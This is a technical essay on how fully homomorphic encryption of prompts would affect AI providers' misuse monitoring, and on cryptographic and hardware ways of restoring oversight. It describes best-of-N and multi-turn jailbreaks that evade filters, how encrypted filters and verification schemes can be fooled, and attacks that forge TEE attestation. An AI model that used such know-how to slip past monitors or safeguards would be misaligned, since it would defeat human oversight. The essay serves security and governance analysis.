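AI providers look for misuse by having software read prompts and answers. If customers encrypted their prompts with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), a provider could still check customers' identities and limit their usage, and the model would still refuse many harmful requests. But the provider could no longer notice an attack in progress or find out afterwards what happened. Losing this monitoring matters little for a small model that anyone can download, but much more for a frontier model.

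### How Anthropic finds misuse

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers that check users' inputs and Claude's answers for harmful content. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators respond to a warning by reviewing the activity, trying to identify who is behind it and banning the accounts. They use what they learn to improve the safeguards, and share some of it with governments and the public.

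Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, about twice the 690,000 reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2025). In the later period, the company received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The total can include accounts whose only violation was using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, so it is a poor measure of harmful use.

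Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so investigators looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the people behind the platform returned within days.

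Some misuse shows up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, a rule that has applied to the company's most capable models since 9 June 2026. Employees can read a stored conversation only in limited circumstances, such as after an automatic warning, and a log records each access.

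US law also requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but does not require them to search for it. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of such content in the second half of 2025, up from 613 in the first half.

### What is left under encryption

Suppose a provider ran its model under FHE and only the customers had keys.

| Safeguard | With encrypted prompts | Why |
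|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Survive | The model computes nearly the same answers |
| Identity checks | Survive | Customers still need an account |
| Payment and rate limits | Survive | The provider can count requests and chip time |
| Classifiers on prompts and answers | Fail as an alarm | The provider cannot read the verdict |
| Review of flagged accounts | Fails | There is no readable text to review |
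| Later investigation | Fails | Stored conversations are ciphertext |
| Legal reports of abuse images | Fail | The provider cannot recognise the images |

In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's trained refusals withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations designed to get round them. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct under FHE and tried 2,215 jailbreaks. Averaged over six kinds of attack, 11.0% produced a harmful answer.

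An attacker can keep trying, however. If every attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.89²⁰ = 90%

At Bel-0's speed and the rent assumed earlier, 20 answers of 100 tokens would take about 20 minutes and cost $11. An attacker would probably need more than 20 attempts, because real attempts are not independent, and a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse similar ones. A provider that could read the prompts might ban the account after the first few, but if the prompts were encrypted, it would see only that a customer had sent 20 requests.

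Rate limits and identity checks work best against large-scale misuse. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting Claude's answers in 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to train its own models. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Anthropic looks for such networks partly through account metadata, which encryption would leave readable, and can make suspicious users verify their identity. A provider would also notice 3 million short encrypted answers a day, because at Bel-0's speed they would occupy about 17,000 B200s.

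A single dangerous project may need very little use of a model. One customer of a reseller used Claude to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. If the prompts had been encrypted, Anthropic could still have identified the reseller through the internet connections it shared with a banned network of fake accounts, but would not have known what the reseller's customers were working on.

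People with something to hide already use the privacy options that providers offer. The chikungunya platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing. Investigators could still learn about the platform because its developers also used Claude through other accounts. Encryption would hide more, since under zero data retention classifiers still scan each prompt before the provider deletes it.

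### Monitoring without human readers

Many companies in regulated industries struggled to accept the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search the logs for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, without an Anthropic employee having to read anything. The customer then has to provide staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. This arrangement suits a bank worried about stolen passwords, but it is of little use when the warnings go to the person planning the attack.

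OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that sends OpenAI the category and severity of a suspected violation, but not the text. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the conversation. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties of combining safety monitoring with technical privacy guarantees.

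Customers can hold the encryption keys in both systems, but neither uses FHE. The monitoring software and the model both work on decrypted text. If a provider received only FHE ciphertexts, its software would have no readable text to search.

### A filter that runs on ciphertext

A provider could run its classifier under FHE as well. Small classifiers already run fairly quickly this way; Google's encrypted fraud detector takes about two seconds on a single processor thread, according to Kun. But only the customer can decrypt the result, so the provider would have to rely on the customer to report it, and a customer planning an attack would have a strong incentive to lie.

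Min and colleagues found a way to enforce the verdict without anyone reading it. The server computes an encrypted number g, which is 1 if the request seems safe and 0 if it seems harmful. It then combines the model's answer Y with a prepared refusal R:

Z = gY + (1 − g)R + noise

The customer receives the answer if g is 1 and the refusal if g is 0. The noise is necessary because CKKS is approximate, so g may come out as 0.01 instead of 0. The server represents each token as a list with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the model chose the first, and the refusal uses the last. Without noise, the customer would decrypt (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99) and could tell that the filter had suppressed the first token. With noise, the list might be (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The largest number still marks the refusal, but the random values hide the 0.01 left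 by the first token.

When three existing filters were tested this way, the encrypted versions made the same decision as the plaintext versions in 99.7% of cases. The filter ran on a second GPU while the model was writing, so it did not delay the answer. But the filters were weak. The best, Meta's Llama Guard, lowered the average success rate of attacks from 11.0% to 7.1%, while the other two left it at 11.0% and 10.8%. When an attacker spread a harmful request over several messages, all three filters let through at least 98.5% of the conversations.

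Even if a filter of this kind worked perfectly, the provider would not know when it blocked a request. The provider therefore could not count blocked requests, ban an account or warn anyone, and the customer could try again at once. Min and colleagues acknowledge that human moderators, who can step in when a plaintext filter misses something, cannot read the content under FHE.

### Open-weight models already escape monitoring

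Someone who wants to misuse Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bel-0 runs, can download it, run it at home much faster than Bel-0 does, and retrain it until it stops refusing. An encrypted service gives them no advantage, as with fine-tuning on a private chip.

People who use a closed model have to send their prompts to a provider, because the provider keeps the weights. Encrypted access would let them use a more capable model with nearly the privacy of their own machine. Anthropic's cases suggest that some would want this. One researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, which Anthropic estimates gave only limited help. The Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to models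 whose safeguards it considered weaker. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but its accounts fit the expectation that people blocked by a safeguard look for a way around it.

Encrypted access would still give the provider more control than publishing the weights. Customers could not retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the provider could close accounts or withdraw the service. The provider could also choose which models to offer, because customers cannot use FHE unless the provider builds a version of the model that computes on ciphertexts. A cautious provider could offer only its weaker models in encrypted form, much as Anthropic applies its retention rule only to its strongest ones.

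The risk added by encrypting prompts depends on how much more capable the model is than the best model available for download. For now that risk is close to zero, because the largest models with published FHE speeds have about 8 billion parameters and are open-weight.

### Who needs confidential prompts

Hospitals, law firms and banks often work under rules about who may see their information. Anthropic's customers gave privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples, and many wanted their own staff to do any human review. Other companies want to protect trade secrets. De Poorter mentions that Samsung banned ChatGPT after employees leaked internal information through it.

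Anthropic's threat report also contains strong evidence for keeping prompts private. Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI company Moonshot of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model. One was an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, whose prompts contained internal code and working login details for several firms. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, reportedly forwarded prompts that included login details for a Russian government database. Employees of Anthropic, an American company, could then read all this. If the customers had encrypted their prompts under their own keys, Moonshot and DeepSeek could have forwarded only ciphertexts, which Claude could not have answered.

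Governments can also demand stored conversations. Anthropic says that a US agency may ask it to preserve data for 90 days, and that national security orders can cover the content of conversations. It reports the number of national security requests it received in 2024 only as a range, from 0 to 99. That is few for a service of Claude's size, but users in countries with fewer legal protections may have more to fear from their own governments. FHE would protect the text of their conversations from such demands and from breaches.

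### Apple's plan to scan photographs

Messaging companies have faced the same conflict for years. In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the sender and recipient have the keys. Police forces and child-protection groups argue that this hides serious crimes, while many security researchers answer that any built-in access would put all users at risk. One proposed compromise is to check content on the user's device before it is encrypted. In August 2021, Apple announced such a check for photographs that US users upload to iCloud.

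Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains the design. The phone would compute a NeuralHash of each photo, a number that stays the same if someone slightly crops the picture or turns it black and white, and compare it with an unreadable list made from known abuse images. A protocol called private set intersection would keep the result secret from the phone, which would attach it to the photo in an encrypted "safety voucher". Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only once an account had passed a threshold of matches, initially 30, because each match would supply one share of the key needed to open them. Employees would then look at small copies of those photos and report confirmed cases to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children.

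The threshold protected against errors. Apple (2021) compared 100 million harmless photos with the list and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average and would be extremely unlikely to contain 30. Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

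Critics mostly accepted the cryptography and objected to what else the system could search for. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared governments would use it for mass surveillance. The phone would look for whatever was on the list, and its owner could not see which images it contained. Apple acknowledged that someone might force a child-safety organisation to add other pictures. It planned to use only entries that organisations under two different governments had both supplied, and to have employees check every match. Both protections were Apple's policy, which a government could try to change by law.

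Caudill (2021) complained that Apple had published very little about how NeuralHash worked. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced different images with the same hash.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and later dropped it (Boorghani, *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*). In 2023 the company explained that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

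An AI provider that put a filter on its customers' devices would face the same objection, because a government could demand that the filter also report political questions. Apple searched for copies of known images, but harmful prompts are usually new text, so the provider would need a classifier that judges meaning, and such classifiers make far more mistakes. In Min and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard rejected 1.37% of ordinary harmless requests, more than 400,000 times Apple's measured rate. If the provider flagged customers after 30 rejected prompts, a customer would on average be wrongly flagged after about 2,200 harmless prompts.

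Apple also controls the software on its phones, but business customers often write their own programs to send prompts to a model. A customer planning an attack could leave the filter out, unless the provider required proof that each prompt had passed it.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports alongside automatic detection as a source of cases, but user reports would help less with encrypted prompts than they do with encrypted messages. Someone who receives a threat can show it to the messaging company, even if the company cannot read it in transit. When a criminal asks a chatbot to write malware, the victim is not part of the conversation, and the criminal has no reason to report it.

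## Can a hidden computation be proved to obey a rule?

A customer can prove that an encrypted prompt meets a stated condition, such as being rated harmless by a certain classifier, without showing the prompt to anyone. Such proofs have required much less computation since 2026, but they still need the customer's cooperation and a rule that can be written as a circuit. The operator can prove much less, because it does not know what the ciphertexts contain.

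### Did the operator run the right program?

FHE hides the data from the operator but gives the customer no evidence of what the operator did with it. A cloud company that promised an 8-billion-parameter model could run one with 1 billion and keep the savings. It could also ignore the prompt and encrypt an answer of its own with the customer's public key. Either way, the customer would decrypt plausible text.

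Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) found in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that virtually all FHE schemes and applications assume an operator who follows instructions. A dishonest operator threatens the customer's privacy as well as the correctness of the result. By adding a number it has chosen, it can cause wrong answers that gradually reveal the key. It learns of each one when the customer complains or asks for a second run.

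One remedy is an authentication code, extra data that lets the customer detect tampering. *vFHE* (Lou, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Suppose the data are 3 and 4. The customer picks two secret multipliers, 2 and 5, computes the checksum 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26, and encrypts all three numbers. The customer asks the operator to multiply the data by 10, and the operator returns encryptions of 30, 40 and 260. The customer decrypts them and confirms that 2 × 30 + 5 × 40 = 260. If the operator had changed the 40 to 41, the sum would have been 265, which doesn't match the returned checksum of 260.

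This check takes little extra computation, since it adds only one row to a large matrix. But an operator who multiplied everything by 11 would return 33, 44 and 286, which would pass the check because 2 × 33 + 5 × 44 is also 286. The checksum detects a change to a single result but not the consistent use of wrong weights, so it would not expose the cloud company that substituted a smaller model.

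Another method mixes the real data with test values whose results the customer already knows. The customer might fill four slots with 3, 7, 7 and 4, where 7 is the real input and 3 and 4 are tests. If the job is to double each number, the customer expects 6 and 8 in the test slots and two equal numbers in the others. Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, broke this method using FHE itself. The operator compares the slots under encryption and obtains an encrypted list, (0, 1, 1, 0), that marks the repeated value. The operator then uses this list to put correct results in the test slots and false ones in the rest, for example (6, 0, 0, 8), without learning which slots are which. The attack always succeeds unless the customer withholds the material the operator needs for comparisons, but then the operator could not bootstrap either.

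### Proofs of correct execution

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. An operator can use one to show that an output ciphertext is the result of running a particular circuit on an input ciphertext. This also works when the operator contributes secret data of its own, such as a model's weights. Authentication codes cannot cover the operator's data because only the customer can create the codes.

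When the weights are secret, however, the basic proof shows only that some set of weights produces the result. Viand and colleagues suggest that the operator first publish a commitment to the weights, such as a hash. The customer can then test the model on questions with known answers, and each later proof shows that the operator is still using the same weights.

In 2023 tests, multiplying two ciphertexts took 0.002 seconds. Proving that multiplication with Groth16, a widely used proof system, took 196 seconds, about 100,000 times as long, though the customer could check the proof in 0.002 seconds. Rinocchio, a proof system that works directly with polynomials, took 0.32 seconds to prove the same multiplication but 443 seconds to prove a slightly longer circuit. Running the multiplication inside a trusted execution environment took 0.15 seconds but required trusting the chip's maker.

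Newer systems generate proofs much faster. *Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026) proves one TFHE bootstrapping in 7.3 seconds, compared with 25 minutes for an earlier system from Zama. The customer can check the proof in 32 milliseconds. Computing one encrypted logic gate, which is mostly a bootstrapping, takes 71 milliseconds, so producing the proof takes about 100 times as long as the encrypted computation.

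This adds to the overhead of FHE. If someone achieved the same ratio for CKKS on Bel-0's chips, proving a 100-token answer would take nearly two hours and cost about $56. Even this estimate assumes that proof systems for CKKS improve, since Yeoh and colleagues note that an earlier one does not support bootstrapping.

An overseer would gain little from such a proof. It confirms that the operator ran a declared circuit on a particular ciphertext, but not what the ciphertext contains. An inspector could confirm the same thing by repeating the job. Viand and colleagues designed their scheme so that checking a result may require the secret key, reasoning that only someone who can decrypt the result benefits from checking it. Verifiable FHE thus protects the customer from a dishonest operator but leaves an overseer unprotected if the customer is dishonest.

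### A proof that a classifier accepted the prompt

The customer knows the prompt and can therefore prove things about it. Suppose a regulator requires every encrypted prompt to score below a threshold t on a certain classifier. The regulator publishes the threshold and a hash of the classifier's weights W. The customer sends the operator a ciphertext (a, b), along with a zero-knowledge proof that they know a key s, a message m and an error e for which

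1. b = a·s + Δm + e (mod q),
2. e is smaller than a fixed limit, and s is the key the customer registered,
3. m is a valid sequence of tokens, and
4. the classifier with weights W gives m a score below t.

The first three conditions prevent the customer from encrypting one prompt and proving something about another. The toy ciphertext with the mask (100, 200) and the body 534 encrypts the message 1 under the key (3, 5), with an error of 2. Limiting the error to 128 prevents the customer from claiming that the message is 0 and the error 258. But the customer could also claim a different key. With the key (1, 2), a·s is 500, so the same ciphertext would contain the message 0 with an acceptable error of 34. The proof therefore also has to cover the registered key.

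The proof can be much shorter than the computation it covers. The customer records every intermediate value of the computation and commits to the list with a hash. The customer can then restate the claim that each value follows from earlier ones as a claim that two polynomials are equal. The checker picks a random point, and the customer shows that both polynomials have the same value there. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at d points at most. If the degree is about a million and there are 2^64 points to choose from, a false claim passes with a probability of about 2^−44, which designers can reduce by using a larger set of points. To keep the data secret, the customer adds random polynomials that mask the revealed values.

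In practice, the customer can derive the point from the hash instead of waiting for someone to pick it. The operator checks the finished proof without the secret key and refuses any ciphertext that lacks a valid proof. It therefore knows that every prompt it processes has passed the classifier, which it could not know from a filter that runs under FHE because it cannot read that filter's verdict.

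As with that filter, the operator learns nothing about rejected prompts, here because they never leave the customer's machine. The customer also needs a readable copy of the classifier to make the proof, and can use it to test different wordings in private until one passes.

Parts of this design already work. Yeoh and colleagues built a digital token that stores the amounts of up to 1,022 kinds of asset in one lattice commitment, which resembles an LWE ciphertext. The owner can prove in about half a second that no amount is negative and that a transfer neither creates nor destroys value. The fourth condition is harder because it requires a proof about a neural network.

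### How quickly can someone prove what a neural network computed?

In 2024, zkLLM became the first proof system to cover a language model with 13 billion parameters. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that zkLLM's proving time was under 15 minutes, and that zkPyTorch, a later system, took 150 seconds per token on Llama-3 8B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on Llama-2-7B.

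Two faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system for models with public weights.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | Yes |
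| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 150 s per token | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 111 tokens per second on one H100, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s on one GPU | No |

FlashProve benefits because its model uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents.

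In September 2026 Ansari rated proofs of inference as needing more research and found that none of four vendors offered them, because the overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use with frontier models. FlashProve has since shown that such proofs are feasible for very large models. An overhead of 70 times would still be far too high for proving every answer a company sells, but it could be acceptable for the few that an overseer selects.

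The classifier for the encrypted prompt could be fairly small. At Sable's speed, proving an 8-billion-parameter classifier's run on a 128-token prompt would take 92.5 × 8/32 × 128/4,096 = 0.7 seconds, or somewhat longer because short proofs are less efficient. Bel-0 takes 4.8 seconds to produce its first token, so the proof would hardly delay the answer.

Neither FlashProve nor Sable can yet prove that a hidden computation obeys a rule. Sable's proofs leak information about the computation, and the person who checks a proof from either system normally knows the prompt. A developer would have to keep the prompt secret from that person and combine the proof with one about the ciphertext.

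The customer would also need a powerful computer, because making the proof takes dozens of times as much computation as running the classifier. A customer who can do this for a classifier with 8 billion parameters can easily run Llama 3.1 8B at home and doesn't need an encrypted service for it. The proof would make sense for a closed model, or for one much larger than the classifier, but no published FHE system runs such a model at a useful speed.

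Both new systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because floating-point results vary slightly with the hardware and the order of operations. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A classifier converted this way might accept some prompts that the original would reject. The regulator would therefore have to test the whole-number version and name it in the rule.

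### Proving less to save time

Some systems save time by proving only a random part of the computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks samples of the calculation against the provider's normal floating-point results, within a tolerance. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each sample misses the fault with probability at most 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability at most 2^−105. Even a provider who tried 2^64 times would have only about a 2^−41 chance of escaping detection.

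At these settings, however, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about paying for a large model and getting a small one. An overseer looking for a forbidden answer needs a stricter limit, because the dangerous part may be only a few lines long. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth requires 6.6 times as many samples and roughly 6.6 times as much proving time.

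In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all intermediate values of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the network. This exposes some of the model's weights and some of the values computed from the prompt, so a customer who wants to keep the prompt secret could not use this method.

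Proofs of training also rely on samples. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove a stretch of 512 tokens for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. A training run on 300 billion tokens contains about 590 million stretches, and proving them all for the largest model would take one machine about 2,400 years. An overseer would have to choose a small number of stretches to be proved after the developer has committed to the whole run.

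Encrypting a model's weights prevents others from recognising it by its hash, but a similar proof could solve this problem. A developer could prove that the encrypted weights match those used to produce a published hash, using the four conditions above with the weights in place of the prompt. The proof would have to cover billions of numbers, but each encrypted copy of the model would need only one proof. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, and a proof about the weights would extend this idea to encrypted models.

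Most of these newer proof systems, including FlashProve, Sable and Northstar, rely on hash functions, so the quantum algorithm for structured lattices doesn't threaten their proofs, though it may threaten the FHE ciphertexts those proofs describe. Groth16 is more fragile because it uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, and needs a trusted setup. Anyone who kept the secret random numbers from that setup could forge proofs.

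### An overseer who takes part in the computation

A customer who makes a zero-knowledge proof has to know the rule in detail, but with MPC the overseer can keep it secret. The customer enters the prompt, the overseer enters the classifier's weights, and they compute the score together without either seeing the other's input. The overseer learns only whether the score is below the threshold. The customer never receives the classifier, so they cannot tune a prompt against it on their own.

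However, MPC does not force participants to enter their real inputs. A customer could enter a harmless prompt for the check and send the operator an encryption of a different one. To prevent this, the joint computation would also have to confirm that the ciphertext sent to the operator encrypts the prompt being checked, as in the first three conditions of the proof.

Threshold FHE offers another solution. The customer and the overseer each hold a share of the secret key, and the operator runs the language model and the classifier on the same encrypted prompt. The customer and the overseer first decrypt the classifier's verdict together, and the overseer helps decrypt the answer only if the verdict is favourable. A customer who refuses to decrypt the verdict therefore gets no answer.

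Verifiable FHE becomes useful to the overseer in this arrangement because, without it, a dishonest operator could return an encryption of "harmless" for every prompt. The customer needs the proof too. Otherwise, the operator and the overseer could trick the customer into decrypting a piece of the prompt by passing it off as the verdict.

Even an honestly computed verdict reveals one bit, and an overseer who could keep changing the rule could reconstruct the prompt from many verdicts. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one token, and 2,176 are enough for a 128-token prompt. The customer would want the overseer to commit to one classifier in advance and use it only once on each prompt.

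A large classifier would also cause a lot of traffic, about 45 gigabytes for a 128-token prompt at the 350 megabytes per token estimated earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model. The tokens can go through the layers together, so 3,200 exchanges at 50 milliseconds each would delay the whole prompt by 160 seconds. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* found an MPC-based check faster than the zero-knowledge proofs available early in 2026, but FlashProve and Sable have since changed that comparison. A treaty inspector might accept a delay of several minutes for a few selected jobs, but few customers would accept it for every question to a chatbot.

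### Keys that reveal one chosen result

Functional encryption lets an overseer learn a result without the customer's help during the check. An authority holds a master key and derives a separate key for each permitted function. Anyone with the key for a function f and an encryption of x can compute f(x) in readable form, but learns nothing else about x.

A weighted sum shows how this can work. Suppose a filter looks for three warning signs in a prompt and gives them the weights 3, 5 and 2. A prompt with the first and third signs corresponds to the list (1, 0, 1) and scores 5. All arithmetic is modulo 101, and the master key is (17, 60, 88). The customer adds the master key to the list and gets the ciphertext (18, 60, 89).

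The authority gives the overseer the weighted sum of the master key, which is 3 × 17 + 5 × 60 + 2 × 88 = 527, or 22 modulo 101. The overseer computes the same weighted sum of the ciphertext, 3 × 18 + 5 × 60 + 2 × 89 = 532, or 27 modulo 101. The difference, 27 − 22 = 5, is the score. The overseer cannot tell from 22 which signs were present, but a score of 5 can only come from the second sign alone or from the first and third together. This toy version is safe for only one message, and real schemes use fresh randomness for each.

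Existing functional encryption schemes compute weighted sums fairly efficiently, and some can also compute sums of products of two hidden numbers. Researchers have designed schemes for arbitrary circuits, but these are far too slow for a neural network. An overseer could therefore use functional encryption to compute a simple score, but not to run a classifier that depends on the meaning of a prompt.

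Every additional key also weakens the customer's privacy. An overseer with keys for three independent weighted sums could solve three equations and recover the whole list in the example. The authority could also issue a key with the weights (1, 0, 0), which reveals the first entry directly, so customers have to trust whoever holds the master key. The overseer, in turn, needs to know that the list describes the prompt the operator is processing. The customer would have to supply a zero-knowledge proof of this, which makes the method much less simple.

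### Rules that do not fit into a circuit

All these techniques require an exact rule. A circuit can test whether a model is on an approved list, whether a dataset contains certain files, or whether a score is below a threshold. It cannot directly test whether a customer intends to harm someone. If the hospital's security firm and the criminal send the same prompt, a circuit that receives only the prompt gives the same result for both.

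A classifier turns a vague rule into an exact one, but it makes mistakes. The chance that Sable's checker accepts a false proof is about 2^−103, but even the best filter in the HE-Guardrail tests stopped only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A customer could attach a valid proof to a prompt that the filter had wrongly accepted. For vague rules, better classifiers would help an overseer more than stronger proofs.

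### Computations that nobody declares

A proof covers one computation that someone has chosen to declare. Song describes a FlashProve-Next proof as evidence about whether the provider has a correct record of a computation, "not about which GPU executed what". Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips and proves that it answered enough permitted questions to occupy 600 of them for a month. The proofs contain no information about the other 400. They also don't show where or when the computation took place, so the developer could have produced them on chips at another site and used all 1,000 for something else.

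An overseer therefore needs a separate account of all the chips and their running time. If proving a job took 50 times as much computing as running it, a data centre that proved every job would spend about 98% of its computing power on proofs. If the overseer instead picked one job in 1,000 at random to be proved, after the operator had recorded them all, the proofs would add about 5% to the computing needed. Customers would have to keep their prompts and the random numbers used for encryption to produce a proof on request.

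Customers with something to hide are the least likely to cooperate. A cloud operator can refuse to run encrypted jobs without a proof, and honest customers would probably accept this if the proof took a second or two. But a company that encrypts jobs in its own data centre has no independent operator to refuse it, so a law or treaty would have to require the proof.

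## What rules on keys, hardware and permitted workloads could restore inspection?

A regulator who cannot read an encrypted job could require the company to run it on protected chips instead, deposit its key with the authorities, or get a licence first. Any of these rules would let the regulator inspect more of the job on the eight rented accelerators. They mostly stop working when the job moves to machines the rules do not cover, and protected chips also require trust in their maker.

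### How a protected chip reports what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps data readable inside a chip and encrypts them in the machine's main memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time a protected job starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the job holds in memory.

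Language models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. On Nvidia's B200, data travel encrypted between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs, according to Asad and Grunseid in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

The chip can also prove which software it runs, which is called attestation. While the machine starts up, each layer of software records a hash of the next layer before handing over control. An overseer sends the machine a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing the hashes and that number, which shows that the report is new. The overseer then compares the hashes with those of the software it approved, and they will not match if someone has changed even one line of the software. The overseer also needs to know which program a hash stands for, so developers try to make builds reproducible,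 so that anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical file.

The company could send its encrypted documents to a TEE on the eight accelerators, where the language model and a misuse classifier would both read them as plaintext. The cloud operator would see neither the documents nor the answers. The regulator could confirm by attestation that the approved classifier was running and that the program would send a warning if a prompt looked dangerous. Under FHE, only the company could read that warning. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes such a design, in which flagged conversations go to a second private system for a decision.

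### What the protection costs

Measurements of the overhead of confidential computing vary widely. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz found that the overhead on an H100, an older Nvidia chip, shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues repeatedly swapped models in and out of the GPU, which required encrypting and decrypting the weights each time. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith kept one model loaded and sent it a steady stream of requests.

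| Measurement | Chip and job | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, inference | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, swapping models | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, two models | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, well-configured inference | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, poorly configured inference | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

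Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Much of the overhead comes from the encrypted channel between processor and GPU, where each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a step of text generation needed 181 commands and took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. When the software bundled the commands into one, the step took only 1.04 times as long. In training, the overhead comes from encrypting the data that GPUs constantly exchange.

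At the assumed rent of $32 an hour for eight B200s, a 3% overhead costs the company about a dollar an hour. Bel-0 costs about 29,000 times as much as ordinary inference.

If the training overhead stayed the same on 100,000 chips, which nobody has measured, protecting a run of 10²⁶ operations would add less than $20 million to its $120 million bill. A developer could then afford to hide a frontier run from a cloud operator, provided the TEE contained no monitoring software. Power measurements might still reveal the training, since Asad and Grunseid found that protection leaves energy use unchanged or slightly lower. But Nvidia's profiling tool stops tracing the GPU in protected mode, so an inspector would get less detail from inside the chip.

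### Attacks on TEEs

Intel and AMD design their TEEs to resist a malicious administrator, but not someone who can tamper with the machine itself. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between the processor and its memory. They built it for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeats. The researchers used this to extract a key on which an Intel machine's attestation depends, and could then sign reports for any software. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own while running GPU jobs with no protection.

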